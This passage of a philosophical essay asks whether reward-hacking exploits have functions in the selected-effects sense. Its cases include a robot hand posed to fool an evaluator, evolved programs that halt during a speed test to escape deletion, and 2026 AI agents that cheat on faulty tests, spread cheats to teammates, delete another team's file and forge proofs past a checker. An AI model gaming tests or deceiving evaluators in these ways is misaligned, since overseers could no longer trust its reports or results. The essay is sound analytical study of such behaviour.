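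A frozen policy need not fail. If someone runs the old weights in the old game years later and the boat still hits its targets, the circling is performing whatever function it gained in training, since neither the recency requirement nor the end of learning removes that function. If the boat misses, its owners can compare the weights, number by number, with a copy saved when training ended, a test that doctors lack. A difference that spoils the timing is a malfunction. If the weights match, the cause is probably outside them, such as a faster computer that makes the targets reappear after fewer key presses.

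This test assumes that the saved copy was sound, but training sometimes ruins behavior that it had earlier produced. Leike and colleagues removed the worst quarter of their runs partly because A2C is prone to sudden collapses in how much it varies its actions. Suppose a late update of this kind ruined the boat's timing just before its owners saved the weights. The file would be undamaged, but the boat would miss targets that it had hit on earlier laps in the same conditions. A theorist who takes the successful laps as the standard could call this a malfunction. It would be just as reasonable to say that training had replaced the old habit with a worse one. To choose between these descriptions, we would need to know how much a habit can change and still be the same habit, which the definitions of function don't specify.

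## Other early exploits tested against the same three conditions

Some other early exploits came from the same kind of training as the CoastRunners boat. Others came from evolutionary search, in which a program copies and varies whole policies, or from a program that compared its options just before it acted. Two exploits can look alike but differ in whether they meet the conditions on history, reproduction and contribution.

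### A bicycle that rode in circles

Eighteen years before CoastRunners, a simulated bicycle also went round in circles for reward. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. To teach it to reach the goal, they used shaping, a technique borrowed from behavioural psychology. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but at first did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles near its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

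Here the researchers did add the misleading reward themselves, which is the problem Krakovna and colleagues mistakenly saw in the boat's case. The circling meets the history condition in the same way as the boat's, because earlier circles earned reward and training strengthened the habit.

Circling may meet the contribution condition in two ways. A bicycle is very stable when ridden in circles of a certain size, and the agent lost reward when it fell over. Training may therefore have favoured circling both because it collected the bonus and because it kept the bicycle upright, in which case circling has two functions. If the researchers had removed the bonus, circling would have lost the first function but could still have performed the second.

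### When a loop earns nothing

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which shaping rewards are safe to add. Their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, starts from a number Φ(*s*), called the potential, for every situation *s*. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres, so that it rises as the bicycle gets closer. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns a shaping reward of

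*F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*

where *γ* is the discount factor. If *γ* = 1, the reward is just the change in potential. Suppose the bicycle passes through the situations *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and returns after *n* steps to where it started, so that *s*ₙ = *s*₀. Its total shaping reward is

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)]

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, leaving Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀), which is zero because the loop ends in the state where it began.

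For example, a bicycle might circle from 100 metres from its goal to 80 metres and back. With one point for each metre gained and no penalty for metres lost, it earns 20 points per circle. With the potential-based reward, it earns 20 points on the way in and loses 20 on the way out.

If the discount factor *γ* is below 1, the same cancelling gives a discounted total of *γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) after *n* steps. With *γ* = 0.99, a circle of 20 steps that starts 100 metres from the goal earns about 18 points. As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero whatever the route, so a bicycle that circles for ever collects 100 points in total, the same as one that rides straight to the goal, where the potential is zero. The shaping reward therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer circling.

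Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are best, provided the potential is zero wherever an episode can end. They also proved that no other form of shaping reward based on these transitions guarantees this in every environment. The theorem covers only the best policies, so an agent may still pick up a poor habit while learning.

The result helps with the contribution condition. If an agent settles into a loop even though its shaping reward has this form, the loop gained no lasting advantage from the shaping, so its function must come from some other reward or effect. The theorem alone would not have prevented the CoastRunners loop, because the boat's points were the main reward rather than an addition to one. The researchers would first have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing.

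### The flipped brick

A later exploit shows how a small error in a shaping reward can determine what training favours. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted seven and a half seconds. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the agent learned nothing, because random movements almost never produced one.

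They therefore added smaller rewards for the stages of the task. Having the fingers around the brick earned 0.125, lifting the brick at least 3 centimetres off the table earned 0.25, and stacking it earned 1. While they were designing these rewards, the agent learned to flip the brick over, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was on the bottom face. The agent could raise that face by turning the brick upside down, without picking it up.

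The flip raised the reference point, which earned the reward, so on a selected-effects theory the flip's function is to raise the reference point. Its function cannot be to lift the brick, because flipping did not lift it. Popov and colleagues found a related failure in which the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it. Letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began, so training favoured holding on.

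The history condition is slightly less straightforward here than for an agent that simply repeats rewarded actions, because training adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate of future reward, which can shift the arm towards a movement it has never made. But the critic learns from rewards the arm has received, so it is very unlikely to have settled on a high estimate for flipping before some flips had been rewarded.

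The method also stores past movements and trains on random samples of them, up to 40 times for each new step, so a single lucky flip early on could influence the weights many times. The program reuses a record of the flip rather than the flip itself, although this might look like copying. Later flips depend on the earlier one only through many small changes to the weights, as later laps of the lagoon depend on earlier laps. A theorist who doubts that later laps are copies will also doubt that later flips are.

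### Rewards learned from judgements

In CoastRunners the score and the reward presumably rose together, but in a game of Pong they did not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without showing them the score in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A judge compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on the predicted reward.

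In one test, the researchers fitted the predictor only to clips from the start of training. Some agents then learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to win any, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. This is probably because an agent early in training loses nearly every point, so the clips would teach the predictor that missing the ball is bad but very little about what winning looks like.

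The judge in these tests was a program that always chose the clip with more points, although people often cite this exploit as a result of human feedback. The exploit arose from when the researchers collected the comparisons, not from poor judgement.

The rallies did not change the game's score, so scoring cannot be their function. Returning the ball prevented a lost point, which raised the predicted reward, and either effect could be its function. The endless repetition is probably a side effect. A rally with more varied shots would have prevented just as many lost points, so nothing suggests that training favoured the repetition itself.

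In another case, the evaluators' mistakes helped produce the exploit. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was learning from human feedback to grasp an object. It instead put its robot hand between the camera and the object, so the hand appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluator approved. Training would not have favoured this position if the evaluator had watched from the side, so the position was selected for looking like a grasp.

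Deceiving an observer is a common biological function. Some harmless flies look like wasps because birds left wasp-like flies alone, so their stripes have the function of misleading birds. The evaluator's approval helped strengthen the hovering, and the contribution condition doesn't require that approval to have been correct.

### A parent made from fifty offspring

All these agents learned by gradual changes to one set of weights, so it is doubtful that their learning involved copying. Evolutionary search is more likely to meet the reproduction condition. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s to train networks to play Atari games, including Q\*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms.

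The method starts with one network of about 1.7 million weights. In each round the program makes 798 offspring by adding random noise to the parent's weights, and each offspring plays one episode. The program keeps the 50 with the highest scores and averages their weights to make the next parent, counting higher scorers more heavily. The best offspring supplies about 8 percent of the average and the fiftieth about 0.02 percent.

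In one run, the agent stopped trying to finish the level and began baiting an enemy. It jumped off the platform when the enemy was next to it, the enemy followed, and the agent earned points for the kill. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points to gain another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a slightly later account, says that a bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter also co-wrote that account, so it may be a correction. Either way, the kills raised the score, and the score determined which offspring contributed to the next parent, so the contribution condition holds.

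The agent's other exploit used an unknown bug. It completed the first level, then hopped about seemingly at random while the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved like this. According to Lehman and colleagues, the agent had to complete the level in a specific sequence. That sequence contributed to the score, but the later hopping may not have. Nobody reported what happened if the agent stood still after completing the level.

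This exploit also failed more often than it worked. When the researchers ran the finished network 30 times from slightly different starts, 22 runs ended with low scores. Frequent failure need not count against a function, since mating displays often fail too. During training each offspring played only one episode, so a network that triggered the bug in that episode would rank at the top, however unreliable it was.

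Whether the agent's habits descended from earlier ones by copying depends on whether averaging counts as copying. Each offspring is clearly a copy of its parent with small changes. If a weight in the parent had been higher, it would have been higher in all 798 offspring. The next parent is an average of the 50 chosen offspring, so raising a weight in one of them would also have raised it in the next parent, but by less. If the ranking had stayed the same, an increase of 0.1 in the top scorer's weight would have raised the new parent's by about 0.008.

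This is like inheritance with fifty parents whose traits blend. It is closer to biological reproduction than the boat's training probably was, because the program discards the 748 unselected candidates without moving the next parent's weights away from theirs. The jumps are not copies of each other, but Millikan's theory can treat them as it treats hearts, which are alike because copied genes produce them.

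A similar algorithm from OpenAI complicates this conclusion. It also scores hundreds of noisy versions of one network, but it tests each noise pattern twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted, and uses the results to estimate a gradient. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a policy-gradient method. In their 24 comparisons after the longer training time, the simple method did significantly better in nine and worse in seven, with no clear difference in the rest. If functions require copying, habits from one algorithm may have functions of their own while similar habits from the other do not. Someone who thinks copying is essential can accept this, but it is hard to see why such a small difference in the arithmetic should matter so much.

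### Programs that played dead

Some digital evolution needs no averaging, because the programs copy themselves. Lehman and colleagues' collection includes an experiment by Charles Ofria on programs that reproduce in a computer's memory, with occasional mutations. Programs could speed up their own replication by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how populations cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to keep the programs from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication speed in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

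Replication speeds stayed level for a while, then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test did not detect the faster ones. When he gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one, programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck and replicated faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking replication speeds along each line of descent.

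The halting meets all three conditions more clearly than any of the exploits that came from training a single network. Ancestors that halted during the test escaped deletion, fast mutants that kept replicating were deleted, and the survivors passed on the code for halting by copying it. The function of halting is to get a program through the test. A mutant that also halted in the normal environment would be malfunctioning. But after Ofria changed the inputs, a program that no longer halted during the test would not have been defective, because the signal it had evolved to detect was gone.

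It also defeats the experimenter's purpose as thoroughly as the boat did. If being unwanted by its designers prevented an exploit from having a function, these programs couldn't have functions either, which seems much harder to believe.

Literal copying does not guarantee a function. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, breeds from the programs that pass the most tests. In one experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in a set of files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave a perfect score to that program and all its rivals. Deleting the files raised scores, but it gave the program that did it no advantage over the others. Any descendants that program left were not there because of the deletion, so deletion has no function on Millikan's definition.

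In another experiment, GenProg had to repair a program that sorted lists, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that passed the tests by always returning an empty list. Returning an empty list helped only the programs that did it, so this behavior could acquire the function of passing the tests.

### A pause chosen on the spot

An exploit can also appear without any earlier behaviour of the same kind. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a console with 2,048 bytes of general memory. The program first examines the memory while a person plays, looking for combinations of bytes whose values tend to go up, such as the score or the level number. It then treats increases in these values as progress and searches for good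 button presses by trying them in an emulator, a program that imitates the console exactly.

In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly. Just before the last piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed.

Murphy's method involves the same cancelling sum as the shaping result. The program weighted each combination of bytes by summing its changes from frame to frame, which leaves only the final value minus the initial one. (An early version also counted the jump from zero to the first value, which wrongly favored measures that started high. Murphy wrote that correcting this greatly improved the results.) A player that judges positions by the level of such a measure gains nothing from a loop, because the measure ends where it began. But the player can gain from stopping if every other move would make the measure fall, as losing at Tetris presumably would.

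The pause seems to fail the history condition. No past pause had brought any benefit, and nothing in the program had become more disposed to pause. If the program met the same full screen again, it would repeat the search and choose to pause for the same reason.

Someone might object that the program did have a history, though a very short one. The emulator ran the options, and pausing did better than other button presses in these trials before the program chose to pause in the game it was recording. On this description, the final pause is there because an earlier pause worked.

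The argument is ingenious, but it has trouble showing that the final pause was copied from the trial one, because the program took both from the same list of candidate button presses. It also implies more than most theorists who accept retention instead of copying would allow. If one round of comparison could create a function, then so could trying two keys in a lock and using the one that turned.

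A derived function, in Millikan's sense, fits the pause more naturally. The search program's purpose was to find button presses that kept its measure of progress high, and it produced the pause by doing this. Murphy wanted the measure to capture the player's idea of progress, but leaving Tetris paused forever makes no progress in the game. So even if the pause has no selected function, it succeeds by the program's measure but fails by the standard Murphy intended.

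### Cheating among AI agents in 2026

Exploits remain common in far more capable systems. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 AI models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that the rates, averaged over 25 scenarios, range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent asked to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

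These rates measure how often models cheat but don't explain why. A model may have deleted the file because similar shortcuts had earned reward in training, or it may have worked out the shortcut on the spot, as Murphy's program did. The behaviour would clearly meet the history condition only in the first case.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), another study from late 2026, followed cheating as it passed from one agent to another. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

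Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents were not being trained. If anything multiplied, it was the cheat, which spread through the shared record.

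Vaid's comparisons are nearly a direct application of Millikan's test for copying. When the record contained no accepted cheats, 9 percent of agents running the older GPT-4.1 cheated, compared with 86 percent when it contained one. Most of the agents that cheated after seeing an example would therefore not have cheated without it. In the first experiment, every cheating agent wrote its own code, so agents copied at most the method, but copying a method is enough to meet Millikan's definition.

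Copying doesn't explain all of the cheating. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated with no example to follow. So some agents in the teams would presumably have cheated whatever their teammates did. The models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw accepted cheats in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

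For cheating to have a function on a selected-effects theory, its success must also have helped it spread. Acceptance clearly helped, since the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But rejection did little to stop cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

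The spread of rejected cheats is compatible with selection for passing the test, so it need not mean that agents follow any example, successful or not. A cheat can succeed by passing the faulty test or by being accepted, and a rejected cheat has still passed the test. Vaid points out that a teammate's cheat shows other agents code that passes, whereas every correct solution fails. Agents could also run the visible tests themselves.

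An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing agents an attempted cheat that fails the test. None of Vaid's experiments included one. If failed cheats spread as readily as working ones, then passing the test would not be the function of cheating, even though each cheat was a copy of another.

The lines of descent were also short. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. Selected-effects theories set no minimum number of generations, but a habit that ends with the first problem has had little chance to undergo selection.

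Success played a clearer part when mathematical agents at Google DeepMind began cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a weakness in the software that checked its proofs. The agent could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true while its text stayed the same. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. A fake proof entered the library only if it fooled the checker, so fooling the checker helped cause the spread of fake proofs.

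In the table below, "doubtful" under reproduction means that earlier instances of a habit affect later ones only through small changes to one network. A theorist who accepts differential retention could say those cases meet a weaker condition if the habit outlasted competing habits.

| Exploit | How it arose | History | Reproduction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling bicycle | Reinforcement learning with a shaping reward | Met | Doubtful | Met for collecting the bonus, and perhaps for staying upright |
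| Flipped Lego brick | Reinforcement learning with stored experience | Very probably met | Doubtful | Met for raising the reference point |
| Endless Pong rallies | Reinforcement learning on a predicted reward | Met | Doubtful | Met for preventing lost points, probably not for repetition |
| Robot hand that seemed to grasp | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Met | Doubtful | Met for looking like a grasp |
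| Baiting the enemy in Q\*bert | Evolutionary search | Met | Largely met, by blending | Met for scoring |
| Blinking platforms in Q\*bert | Evolutionary search | Met | Largely met, by blending | Met for the way of finishing the level, unknown for the later hopping |
| Playing dead | Evolution of self-copying programs | Met | Met | Met for passing the test |
| Deleting the answer files | Evolutionary program repair | Not met | Available, but not because of the deletion | Not met, since rivals gained equally |
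| Pausing Tetris | Search just before acting | Not met, unless trials in the emulator count | Not met | The effect caused a choice, not copying or lasting retention |
| Cheating on faulty tests | Agents reading teammates' code | Met for later cheats | Met for the method | Met for acceptance, untested for passing the test |
| Fraudulent proofs | Agents using a shared library | Met for later frauds | Probably met | Met for fooling the checker |
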